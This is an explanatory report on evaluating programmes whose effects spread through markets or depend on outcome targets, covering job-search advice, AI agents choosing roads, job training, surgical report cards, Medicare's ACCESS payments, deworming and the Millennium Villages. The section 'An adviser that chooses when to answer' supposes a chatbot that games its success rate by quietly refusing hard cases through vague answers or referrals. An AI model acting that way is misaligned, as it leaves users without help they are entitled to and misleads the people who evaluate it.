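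The gain of 0.14 points is consistent with very different numbers of new jobs. If the advised job seekers took no jobs from anyone else, it amounts to about 760 extra short-term hires. But the same gap would appear if the emails had created no jobs and had only moved about 250 from the comparison group to the advised group, which was twice as large. Behaghel and colleagues tried to measure such spillovers in two ways, including a comparison with areas they had randomly left out of the experiment, but neither estimate was precise enough to be informative.

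The researchers did find signs of crowding at individual employers. They recommended some employers to about 41 job seekers each and others to about 85. Applications succeeded 0.77% of the time at the first group and 0.66% at the second, a fall of 13% (p = 0.09). But the extra recommendations increased the number of applications by only about 4%, so crowding alone would have cut the success rate by only about 4%, even if the employers had made no additional hires. Much of the fall is probably due to chance or to less suitable applicants among the extra people.

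An early draft, *Directing job search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2020), reported that employers featured on the site made 4% more hires on permanent contracts. However, those employers may have taken workers whom other employers would have hired.

More recent work has focused on what makes a recommendation good for one person. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with the French employment service. Rankings that combined how much a person would like a job with their chance of getting it led to more clicks and applications than the service's existing algorithms. The paper's model assumes that the chance of being hired depends on the job seeker and the vacancy, not on how many other people see the same recommendation. If the same vacancy ranked highly for thousands of people, each person's chance of getting it would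 fall. Bied and colleagues describe the experiments as tests of competing designs, not of the effects of a large-scale launch.

### Fifty AI agents on two roads

When AI agents act for their users, similar advice can turn directly into similar behaviour. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. Each agent was a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers using it, so the average travel time was

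60 + 160 × (share on one road − ½)²

An even split gives 60 minutes. The agents knew their own recent travel times, and most also received a message before each choice:

| Message to all agents | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes |

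With the warning, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. When the split was 47 to 3, any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. The agents mostly made the same choice even though their travel histories and their instructed attitudes to lost time differed.

Groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split and averaged 62 minutes, both with yesterday's times and with the tip and warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices largely balanced out.

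In groups of 15 agents and five people, all of whom received the tip and warning, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. People in groups without agents took 62 minutes, so about half of the 36-minute gap is time the agents lost, and the other half is time the people gained from the agents' mistake. An evaluator who compared only the agents and people in the mixed groups would wrongly conclude that letting an agent choose adds 36 minutes. The 20-point gap in the job example combines a gain and a loss in the same way.

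The share of agents who receive a message can reverse its effect. In groups of 20 agents, warning five and giving the rest yesterday's times cut the average trip time from 71 minutes to 65. Warning all 20 raised it to 95. An evaluator who tested the warning on a quarter of the agents could therefore reasonably recommend warning everyone, which would add 24 minutes to the average trip.

The effect varied between models. The warning added only about three minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and five with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it could reason before choosing, averaging 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. All the agents were told to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour. The experiment did not measure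 how much a chatbot's advice varies from person to person. Human users can ignore advice, so they would probably act less alike than the agents did.

### Measuring the effect on a whole market

The most direct way to learn what happens when everyone gets advice is to randomise whole markets, giving it to everyone in some towns and nobody in others. This greatly reduces precision. A study might cover 200 towns with 1,000 job seekers each, of whom 15% would normally find work. If outcomes within a town are only slightly similar, with an r of 0.01, the clustering formula used for the Kenyan trial gives a multiplier of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, so the 200,000 people provide as much information as about 18,000 independent ones. The smallest gain the study could reliably detect rises from about 0.45 to 1.5 percentage points. The gain from the La Bonne Boîte emails was a tenth of the latter figure.

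Randomising markets also requires boundaries that people seldom cross. If job seekers in a town without advice compete for jobs in a town with it, the advice affects both towns and comparing them understates its effects. Altmann's team counted neighbouring municipalities for this reason. Using existing differences between markets instead of random ones brings back confounding. Gautier, Muller and colleagues looked for displacement in a Danish job-search trial by comparing its control group with job seekers in similar counties outside the trial (*Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*). Crépon and colleagues say this work found hints of substantial displacement, but the counties could have differed for other reasons.

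Researchers can separate the direct effect from the spillovers by varying the share of people treated in each market, as in the French and Danish experiments. However, they must then divide the markets among several shares, which leaves fewer markets at each one. Crépon's team had nearly 12,000 people in its main analysis, but only 47 areas without the programme for comparison.

On roads, where conditions can change within a day, an evaluator could use a switchback design, which switches advice on and off for the whole network at random times. The network serves as its own comparison, but the number of independent observations depends on the number of periods, not the number of drivers. Effects can also carry over from one period to the next. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with yesterday's travel times halfway through a run, nearly all the agents rushed to the other road and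 average times stayed between 94 and 100 minutes. Several rounds later, average times had fallen to between 67 and 74 minutes. An evaluator who measured only the first round would have concluded that the new message was no better. Leaving out the first few rounds after each switch would fix this, but it would mean discarding data. The method is much less suitable for job advice, because a person hired during one period may keep the job through many others.

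Researchers can also build a structural model of how people and employers make decisions, fit it to data from a smaller experiment and calculate what would happen if everyone got the advice. This needs fewer markets but relies more on assumptions. A model with a fixed number of jobs implies that everyone who gains a job through the advice displaces someone else, while a standard job-search model implies no displacement. Researchers cannot tell which is right from an experiment that compares only individuals within one market, because both models can produce the same gap between people with advice and people without it.

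## Job training and heart surgery paid or ranked by results

When a government pays or ranks providers by their outcomes, the providers have a reason to choose easier cases, which improves their measured results without improving their service. Economists call this risk selection or cream-skimming. Much of the evidence comes from an American job training programme and published death rates for heart surgery. In 2026 the US government also began tying payments for chronic care, which can include AI, to patients' outcomes.

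### How refusing patients raises a success rate

Suppose a town has 200 patients with the same disease and one clinic that can treat them:

| | Patients | Recover without treatment | Recover with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Severe cases | 100 | 30 | 50 |

If the clinic treats everyone, 140 of its 200 patients recover, a success rate of 70%. The treatment causes 30 of those recoveries, because the other 110 patients would recover anyway. If the clinic refuses the severe cases, its success rate rises to 90%, even though the treatment's effect on each patient hasn't changed. The treatment now causes only 10 recoveries, and if the severe cases find no other treatment, recoveries in the town fall from 140 to 120.

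### Bonuses for job training centres

Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, more than 600 local centres offered training and job-search help to poor Americans. The federal government set targets for each centre, mainly for the share of trainees in work and the average wage of those with jobs, measured either when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. A centre that met its targets could receive a bonus of as much as 20% to 30% of its regular budget. In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), Heckman, Heinrich and Smith studied how these incentives worked, using data from a randomised experiment at 16 of the centres.

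In the notation of potential outcomes, the targets rewarded a high average Y₁, the trainees' results soon after training. The benefit of training one person is instead

benefit = sum over all later years t of (Y₁ − Y₀)/(1 + r)ᵗ − cost

where r is the rate at which future earnings are worth less than present ones. The targets left out both Y₀ and everything after the first few months. Heckman and colleagues explain that managers need quick feedback, whereas estimating Y₀ requires a comparison group, takes years and costs much more than averaging the trainees' wages.

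Even a centre that cared only about its trainees' lifetime gains could have reason to choose easy cases. In Heckman and colleagues' model, such a centre may accept smaller gains for this year's trainees in order to win a bonus that pays for more training next year.

The evidence on whether centres chose easier cases is mixed. One study from the early 1990s estimated that 61.6% of trainees would have found work if eligible people had joined at random; 70.7% actually did. But many eligible people had never heard of the programme or did not want to join, so the centres' choices cannot explain the whole gap. A later study found that, among applicants whom centres had already accepted, people without a high school diploma or recent work were less likely to end up enrolled. At a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, by contrast, caseworkers favoured applicants with low expected earnings, apparently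 to help the neediest. Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed the wider literature in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* and concluded that performance management systems had led centres to choose easier cases, known as cream-skimming, but had mostly failed to increase the average benefit of training.

Cream-skimming seems to have done little to reduce JTPA's total earnings gains. In the clinic example, it reduced the total benefit because the severe cases gained most from treatment. Heckman and colleagues compared the earnings of people with access to training and people at the same earnings rank without it. Among women, the bottom fifth earned nothing in the 18 months after assignment in either group, so the effect there was zero. Above that, the effect was roughly constant up to the top tenth, where it was larger. A centre that picked women with better prospects would therefore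 have lost little or nothing in total gains. This conclusion depends on training leaving everyone in the same order of earnings, which no experiment can verify. Cream-skimming is also still open to the objection that a public programme should help those who need it most.

### Short-term results that did not predict long-term gains

More seriously, the JTPA targets rewarded the wrong results. Heckman and colleagues sorted the men and women in the experiment into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre. For each subgroup, they compared the short-term results that counted towards the targets with the experiment's estimates of training's effect over 18 and 30 months.

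Short-term results were almost unrelated to the gains from training, and in many comparisons the subgroups with better short-term results gained less. In one comparison, each extra dollar of hourly wage at the end of training was associated with an additional gain of $465 over 18 months, but the standard error was $395, and wages explained only 3% of the variation in gains. The most encouraging result was for men, whose 30-month earnings gains were somewhat larger in subgroups where more were working at 13 weeks.

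One possible reason is that good training can lead people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. Another is that most of the variation in Y₁ probably comes from Y₀. People with skills and experience earn more after training largely because they would have earned more anyway.

Estimates for small subgroups are noisy, so a weak correlation was likely even if the short-term measures had some predictive value. However, the findings of five earlier studies of similar programmes ranged from mixed to strongly negative. The most favourable findings came from a programme that trained people for a single occupation, where further study was less likely to delay the gains. In a later book chapter, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith used two methods and again found that short-term results did not predict long-term effects.

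### Adjusting for risk

Risk adjustment is meant to remove the reward for choosing easy cases by comparing each provider's results with what an average provider would have achieved with the same cases. The JTPA targets included such an adjustment for trainees' characteristics and local economic conditions. For surgery, a common formula is

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × average death rate

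A statistical model calculates the expected deaths from patients' records. Suppose the records show whether a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is, while the surgeon can judge the severity herself. With an average surgeon, the patients would fare as follows:

| | Patients | Risk according to the model | True risk | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 200 | 2% | 2% | 4 |
| Mild diabetes | 100 | 6% | 3% | 3 |
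| Severe diabetes | 100 | 6% | 9% | 9 |

A surgeon of average skill who operates on all 400 patients has 16 deaths, as many as the model expects, so her adjusted rate equals the average of 4%. If she refuses everyone with diabetes, she has 4 deaths and the model expects 4, so refusing them doesn't improve her adjusted rate. But if she refuses only the patients with severe diabetes, she has 7 deaths when the model expects 10. Her adjusted rate falls to 2.8%, although she is no better at surgery. Collecting data on the severity of diabetes would let the model correct for this, but she might still select patients using facts it lacks, such as whether they are frail or have nobody at home to help.

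*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even without such private knowledge. First, if good and poor surgeons get similar results with healthy patients but not with sick ones, a poor surgeon can look as good as the rest by operating only on the healthy. Second, surgeons who fear a bad ranking more than they value a good one will avoid sick patients because their results are less predictable. One patient with a 9% risk of death adds about four times as much chance variation to a surgeon's record as one with a 2% risk. A surgeon who operates on only a hundred or so patients a year could drop to the bottom of a ranking because of two or three unlucky deaths.

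### Report cards for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York State began publishing raw and risk-adjusted death rates after bypass surgery for each hospital, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Earlier studies had mostly looked at patients who had the operation, and surgeons choose those patients. Dranove and colleagues also followed about 1.77 million older patients who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994 and were covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over which of these patients they admit. The team compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over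 the same years. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that patients in all the states would have followed the same trend without the report cards.

Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania began operating on healthier patients. Their bypass patients' hospital spending in the year before surgery, which the researchers used as a measure of illness, fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such fall. The next table gives the estimated effects on heart attack patients in percentage points. Sicker patients are those who had been in hospital during the previous year, and the ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's report cards took effect.

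| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | 0.8 to 1.4 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Had angioplasty | −1.7 to −1.0 | −1.7 to −1.5 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.2 to −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Died | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

All the extra bypass operations went to healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Sicker patients got fewer angioplasties, which widen blocked arteries without open surgery, and had more heart failure. The overall rate of heart failure had been about 9%. Deaths among sicker patients also rose, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two timing assumptions. Spending per patient rose by about 4%. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good in their first few years.

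The increase in heart failure among sicker patients is larger than the fall in angioplasties, so missed procedures alone cannot explain it. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and greater caution about all invasive procedures contributed. The estimates also depend on two states, where something else could have changed in the same years. When the researchers compared these states with only three nearby ones, they still found harm to sicker patients, but the increase in heart failure was smaller.

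### The case that the report cards saved lives

Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) credited New York's report cards with large improvements in surgery. Peterson's team estimated that the report cards cut the death rate within 30 days of a bypass by 0.7 percentage points. This was plausible because some poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients, and highly rated hospitals attracted more patients.

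Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall among bypass patients alone, whose death rate within a year dropped by 1.0 to 1.2 points relative to other states. They attribute this to surgeons choosing healthier patients, but the fall was about as large when they separated patients who had recently been in hospital from those who had not. Their explanation therefore requires surgeons to have selected mainly on signs of health that the insurance records do not show, which is possible but cannot be confirmed from those records.

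The results for heart attack patients do not rule out better surgery either. Only about 13% of them had a bypass within a year. If better surgery had cut the death rate among those patients by one percentage point, the rate among all heart attack patients would have fallen by only 0.13 points, less than half the standard error of the estimate. Most older bypass patients had not had a recent heart attack, so the comparison would also miss most of any benefit from better surgery. The report cards may well have improved surgery for patients who got it while harming sicker patients who were turned away. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reports that later work by Chen and Meinecke also found both selection and better care when report cards were public.

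Dranove and colleagues found another benefit. Sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, where care may have been better. They also say the harm might fade as weaker surgeons improved or stopped operating. As a remedy, they suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. In the clinic example, all 200 patients would then count, so refusing the severe cases would lower the measured success rate from 70% to 60%.

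### Medicare payments for technology-supported care

ACCESS is a ten-year test of paying for outcomes in Medicare. It began on 5 July 2026 and is voluntary for patients and healthcare organisations. It covers high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain, depression and several other conditions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lets organisations choose how to deliver care. *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* gives AI-guided exercise therapy overseen by a physical therapist as one example.

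According to CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, an organisation can earn between $180 and $420 per patient for the first year. CMS withholds half of its share until the year ends. The organisation earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their required targets. If 40% do, it earns 40/50, or 80%, of that amount. The reduction can never exceed half.

Several rules make it harder to profit from selecting patients:

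- Most targets depend on where the patient started. Someone whose systolic blood pressure is 160 can meet the target by reaching 145, even though the clinical goal is below 130.
- Patients who drop out or lose touch count as failures, so an organisation cannot improve its results by losing the people who are doing badly.
- An organisation can remove patients only for a few reasons, such as a move out of its area. It may propose extra medical exclusions, but CMS must approve them, and they cannot cover a whole condition.

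The payment formula also gives less reason to refuse hard cases than a ranking does. When between 25% and 50% of patients succeed, total pay is proportional to the number of successes. In that range, a patient who fails adds no income but does not reduce the organisation's pay for other patients. In a ranking by success rate, every failure lowers the provider's rate. ACCESS will also have something like a ranking, because CMS plans to publish each organisation's risk-adjusted results.

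Some incentives to select patients remain. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* points out that the payments do not depend on how ill a patient is. In the track for early heart and metabolic disease, a patient with only high blood pressure has one demanding target, while a patient who also has obesity, prediabetes and high cholesterol has four. If each target has an independent 80% chance of being met, the first patient has an 80% chance of success and the second has a 41% chance (0.8⁴), but the payment for each is $360. Starting points also matter, because a patient whose blood pressure is 131 needs a fall of only two points to get below 130.

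Organisations may also be able to choose a favourable moment to measure. They can report final results for pain and depression up to 180 days early, and a later relapse does not cancel the success. If a patient's symptoms meet the target on a quarter of days, one measurement has a 25% chance of success, but six independent measurements have an 82% chance of including at least one. Real measurements of the same patient are not independent, so the advantage would be smaller. CMS collects quarterly results and says it will use them for monitoring, which might reveal such cases.

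ACCESS pays for outcomes, so an organisation can earn money from patients who would have improved anyway. To measure the programme's effect, CMS planned to randomly assign about 10% of eligible applicants in the first year to a control group and bar them from joining for 12 months. Organisations learn a patient's assignment when they check insurance status, before they have to confirm the diagnosis, so they could still turn away some patients who are allowed to join. A fair evaluation would therefore measure the effect of being offered a place rather than the effect of enrolling.

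The first 12-month care periods end in July 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether ACCESS improves health. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that the program is already set to expand to cover chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco. Medicare was also sending patients letters about ACCESS in November 2026, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026).

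### An adviser that chooses when to answer

In its request for applications, CMS links ACCESS to a wider trend towards charging for AI services by results, and argues that low marginal costs make such pricing more practical. If serving one more customer costs almost nothing, a company paid a fixed fee for each success loses little when a case fails, so it would have little financial reason to refuse hard cases. But if customers choose between AI advisers by comparing success rates, refusing hard cases becomes profitable again.

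An AI adviser can refuse a case without appearing to, by telling the user to see a professional or by giving an answer too vague to follow. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people, 700 with easy problems, who succeed 95% of the time, and 300 with hard problems, who succeed 60% of the time. Its overall success rate is 84.5%. If it stops answering people with hard problems, the success rate among the people it still advises rises to 95%.

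Whether this is good for users depends on what happens to the other 300. If they go to a professional who helps 70% of them succeed, 30 more people succeed than if the chatbot had advised them. If they get no help and only 40% succeed, 60 fewer do. The chatbot's recorded success rate is 95% in both cases. Training a system to maximise success among the users it advises could teach it to decline whenever failure seems likely, even if the developer doesn't intend this.

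Risk adjustment would only partly help. An evaluator might adjust for each question's topic and the user's age, but the chatbot has the whole conversation, which may reveal that the user is in debt or has already ignored similar advice. It could decline to advise those users and beat the adjusted average, like the surgeon who refuses patients with severe diabetes. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to follow everyone who asked a question, including those the chatbot turned away.

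## Aid programmes judged years later: deworming and the Millennium Villages

ACCESS will pay for results after 12 months, but some advice can only be judged after decades. Two African aid programmes are useful precedents. One gave deworming drugs to Kenyan schoolchildren, and researchers could still estimate its effect on their living standards 20 years later. The other, the Millennium Villages Project, cost far more per person, yet its effects remain hard to establish because nobody set up a comparison group at the start.

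### Deworming in 75 Kenyan schools

In 1998 a charity began treating intestinal worms in 75 primary schools in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya where more than 90% of pupils had them. The charity could not afford to start everywhere at once, so it split the schools into three groups of 25, which began treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. In *Worms*, Miguel and Kremer (2004) compared the schools that started early with those still waiting. A phased rollout gives researchers a comparison group without permanently denying anyone the treatment.

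Miguel and Kremer compared whole schools because worms spread from child to child, and comparing pupils within one school would have missed the benefit to untreated classmates. Absenteeism fell by a quarter in the treated schools, but they found no evidence that test scores improved.

The team listed the schools by area and then by number of pupils, and put every third school in the same group, so the assignment was not strictly random. This method works as well as random assignment if nothing else about the schools follows the same pattern of three. The groups were similar at the outset.

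### Living standards 20 years on

Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, followed the same pupils into their thirties. They compared the 50 schools that started deworming in 1998 or 1999 with the 25 that started in 2001. The next table pools surveys from 10 to 20 years after treatment began and gives amounts in dollars adjusted for local prices. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

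| Annual outcome | Comparison group | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per household member | $2,156 | $305 (14%) | −$7 to $617 |
| Person's own earnings | $1,218 | $80 (7%) | −$69 to $229 |
| Household earnings per member | $1,296 | $239 (18%) | −$14 to $492 |

All three intervals include zero. The team had named consumption and own earnings in advance as its main outcomes, and the consumption result just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.058). A study with an 80% chance of detecting an earnings gain of $80 would need about seven times as much data, or some 530 schools.

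The estimate also measures only the effect of an average of 2.4 extra years of deworming, because pupils in the comparison schools eventually got the drugs too. It is probably too low, because treating one school also reduced infection in schools nearby.

The gains were concentrated among pupils who were over 12 at the start, whose consumption rose by $886, or 46%. Younger pupils' consumption fell by an estimated $179. Hamory and colleagues had expected the two groups to look much the same by this point. They suggest that many older pupils in the comparison schools left before any drugs arrived, and older pupils also gained more schooling from the treatment. Those explanations are reasonable, but 46% is a very large effect for a few years of tablets, and some of it is probably due to chance.

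These intervals weaken the case for deworming less than they seem to, because the drugs cost less than $1 per child per year. Hamory and colleagues estimate an annual return of 37%, after counting the cost of the extra schooling that treatment led to. A government might sensibly fund deworming on evidence that would not justify a more expensive programme.

### Why the effect was still measurable

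The researchers knew which group each school had originally been in. Droughts, elections and the arrival of mobile phones affected both groups over the next two decades, so these events did not bias the comparison.

The researchers also had to find the pupils again. In 2003 they began tracking a random sample of about 7,500, and interviewers followed those who moved to Nairobi, Mombasa and other countries. When ordinary searches failed, the team searched intensively for some of the missing people and gave them extra weight to represent the rest. With this weighting, it surveyed 84% of those still alive after 20 years, with similar rates in both groups.

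Suppose the surveys reach 84% of each group and find a gain in consumption of $305 a year. The true gain is zero only if the missing people from treated schools consume about $1,600 a year less than the missing people from comparison schools, which is unlikely. In the emulated trial of AI use and depression, only 16% of participants returned, so an opposite difference among the missing people would cancel the observed one even if it were only a fifth as large.

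The estimated gain in participants' own earnings stayed close to $85 in the surveys at 10, 15 and 20 years. Even with good tracking, the estimate became less certain over time as earnings rose and varied more between people.

Earlier measurements would have been a poor guide to the long-term effects. The treatment had no detectable effect on test scores in the first two years. At ten years, treated men were more likely to work in manufacturing, but that difference disappeared when the later surveys were added. Women gained more schooling than men from the treatment, but their estimated gain in consumption was $89, compared with $513 for men. Although this gap could be due to chance, an evaluator who had used schooling to predict later income would probably have expected women to gain more. Short-term targets for American job training similarly failed to predict lasting gains.

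### The "worm wars"

Aiken and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found a programming error in how Miguel and Kremer had counted neighbouring schools. Once they corrected it, the apparent benefit to schools several kilometres away largely vanished, and the estimate of the total effect on attendance became much less certain. In *Estimating deworming school participation impacts and externalities in Kenya* (2014), Hicks, Kremer and Miguel accepted the error but argued that the benefits to closer schools remained, and that including the distant schools mostly added noise.

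A second reanalysis, by Davey and colleagues, found weaker evidence when it treated each year of the rollout separately and stronger evidence when it combined them. The original authors objected that splitting the data threw away much of the information. Both sides used the same records and disagreed only about how to analyse them.

The 20-year study used newly collected data, so the programming error does not affect it. But it depends on the same 75 schools and the same assignment, so it cannot independently confirm the original result. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* points to a separate programme in Uganda, where children with more years of deworming had higher test scores seven to eight years later.

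Part of the wider dispute came from how people read significance tests. According to *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, one review of many trials estimated that mass treatment adds 0.11 kg to a child's weight, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.24. A rival review estimated 0.13 kg, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.24. The two estimates are nearly the same, but only the second is statistically significant.

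### Before and after in the Millennium Villages

The Millennium Villages Project, led by the Columbia University economist Jeffrey Sachs, began in Sauri, Kenya, in 2004 and spread to 14 groups of villages in ten countries. It supplied fertiliser, mosquito nets, clinics, schools and roads all at once, to show that the package could lift people out of extreme poverty within five years. The project cost about $150 per villager per year, roughly as much as the villagers' own income.

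In 2010 the project published its first evaluation, which compared five sites with the same places three years earlier. One of the "biggest impacts" it listed for Sauri was a rise in the share of households with a mobile phone, from 10% to 40%. But phones were spreading all over Kenya. In the rural parts of Nyanza, the province around Sauri, ownership rose from 4% in 2003 to 53% in 2008.

Clemens and Demombynes (2010), in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference*, used these regional trends to estimate what would have happened without the project. Their method, difference-in-differences, is the one that Dranove and colleagues applied to surgical report cards:

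effect = (change in the project villages) − (change in the comparison area)

The project's figures for Sauri cover 2005 to 2008. The regional surveys took place in 2003 and 2008, so Clemens and Demombynes assumed a steady trend and counted three-fifths of the five-year change. For phones, that is three-fifths of 49 points, or about 29. Some of the results, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Share of people or households | Change in Sauri | Change in rural Nyanza | Difference |
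|---|---|---|---|
| Own a mobile phone | 30 | 29 | about 0 |
| Young children sleeping under a treated net | 52 | 31 | 21 |
| Adults tested for HIV in the past year | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Children vaccinated against measles | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| Births with a skilled attendant | −5 | 7 | −12 |
| Children under two with stunted growth | −24 | −2 | −22 |

The phone increase disappears, and the gains in mosquito nets and vaccination shrink by more than half. The estimated reduction in stunting barely changes, because stunting fell steeply in Sauri and hardly at all nearby. Across Kenya and Ghana, the adjusted estimates were often about half the size of the project's own. In Nigeria, where conditions around the village were improving more slowly, the adjustment made less difference.

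Difference-in-differences allows Sauri and the region to start at different levels, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the project. That assumption is doubtful for stunting, which at the start affected 62% of young children in Sauri and about 30% in the region. The planners favoured areas with severe malnutrition, so some of the fall in stunting could be regression to the mean. They also looked for local political support, which could have helped the villages to progress even without the project.

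The result can also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. If phone ownership in Nyanza grew by the same percentage each year instead of by the same number of points, it was about 11% in 2005 and rose by 42 points over the next three years. Sauri would then have fallen 12 points behind. Clemens and Demombynes describe their estimates as better than a before-and-after comparison but not as a rigorous evaluation, which the project's design had made impossible.

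They suggested that at later sites the project could match similar groups of villages in pairs, choose one of each pair at random to receive the programme, and survey both at the start and again after 5, 10 and 15 years. They estimated that about 20 pairs would be enough.

### Three years that were really four

In 2012 the Millennium Villages Project reported in *The Lancet* that deaths among children under five were falling by 7.8% a year in its villages, three times the 2.6% rate in rural areas nationally. Gabriel Demombynes and Prydz explain two errors in this claim in *The Millennium Villages Project Impacts on Child Mortality*.

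The first error was in the arithmetic. The baseline death rate covered the five years before the project, so its midpoint was two and a half years before the start. The later rate covered the project's first three years, so its midpoint was one and a half years after the start. The midpoints are four years apart, but the researchers divided the fall in the death rate by three. Spread over four years, the fall is 5.9% a year.

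The second error was comparing the villages with the national figure of 2.6%, which came mostly from years before the project, when deaths were falling more slowly. In more recent surveys, the national decline was 6.4% a year, slightly faster than in the project villages. The project's researchers withdrew the comparison after other scientists also challenged it.

The evidence for a threefold improvement came from comparing the villages with the wrong years, and the corrected figures remove it. The project may still have saved children, because national averages include cities and the villages might have done worse than the country without help.

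### The final evaluation

After ten years, a new team tried to reconstruct the missing comparison group. In *The Millennium Villages Project* (2018), Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues, including Sachs, used maps, climate data and old household surveys to choose about five villages per country that had resembled the project villages before the project began. They fixed the method before collecting any results, then surveyed both groups in 2015.

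Averaged over ten sites, 30 of 40 outcomes were clearly better in the project villages than in the comparison villages, and none was clearly worse. The project met a third of its targets. In the project villages, 62 of every 1,000 children born died before the age of five, compared with 85 in the comparison villages (a difference of 23, interval 6 to 40). Mosquito net ownership was also higher, at 94% of households against 68%. But the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day was 60% in both groups, and phone ownership was nearly the same, at 72% and 69%.

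Most of the clearest gains were in things the project had supplied or paid for, such as nets, fertiliser and antenatal care. These gains matter, especially if they prevent deaths, but the project had promised an escape from poverty. The estimates also depend on how closely the comparison villages matched the project villages. The three countries with the largest estimated benefits were the three where the team had no suitable early survey data for matching. Mitchell and colleagues accept that poor matching could explain part of the larger estimates.

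An independent team studied a later site in northern Ghana and planned its comparison from the start. Masset, García-Hombrados and Acharya (2020), in *Aiming high and falling low*, found mostly small effects, and none on poverty, undernutrition or child deaths. *Assessing Value for Money in Integrated Development Programmes* (2018) reports that comparable projects elsewhere seemed to achieve similar results for less than half the cost.

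Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project*, argue that the two evaluations are compatible. The Ghana site ran for less than five years instead of ten, and estimates from one site are noisy, so a statistically insignificant result does not mean there was no effect. They acknowledge that all four of them had worked on the project or its evaluation, that the Ghana team had better baseline data, and that confounding may explain some of the difference. Because the Ghana project was both shorter and better measured than the ten longer ones, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the extra years and how much from the weaker comparison.

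Both evaluations ended when the projects did, so they don't show whether the gains lasted. Clemens and Demombynes describe a similar programme in south-west China where incomes had grown faster in the project villages by the time it ended, but the other villages had caught up five years later.

### How often adjustment gets the right answer

The final Millennium Villages evaluation relied on finding untreated villages similar enough to the treated ones. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde devised a way to test whether this kind of comparison works. He took a randomised experiment, replaced its control group with a comparison group from other data, and checked whether the usual statistical methods could reproduce the experiment's result.

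The experiment had given temporary jobs to Americans who struggled to find work, including former prisoners and people who had left school early. Among men, the randomised comparison showed a gain of $886 in annual earnings. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from a national survey. Without adjustment, the programme appeared to have cut earnings by more than $15,000, because most men in the survey already had steady jobs. Adjusting for age, education and past earnings brought the estimates closer to the experimental result, but they still varied widely with the choice of comparison group and model. Some estimates that passed the standard checks were still far from it.

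Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu returned to LaLonde's data almost four decades later and found that modern methods agree with each other much better, provided researchers first drop people who have no counterpart in the other group. This is the overlap condition from the sepsis studies. On one much-studied part of the data, the estimates also come close to the experimental result.

However, Imbens and Xu warn that agreement between methods does not make an estimate correct. They recommend placebo tests, in which researchers apply the same method to an outcome the programme cannot have affected, such as earnings before it began. A sound method should find no effect. In LaLonde's data, the modern methods often found an effect, so their success with later earnings may have been partly luck.

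A company comparing users who followed its chatbot's advice with users who did not could run the same test. If users who followed its savings advice were already saving more in the month before they asked for it, and adjustment doesn't remove that gap, the company has no reason to trust the adjusted gap a year later. Mitchell and colleagues could do much less of this checking, because the project had collected no data in the comparison villages before 2015.

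### Carrying a result to another place

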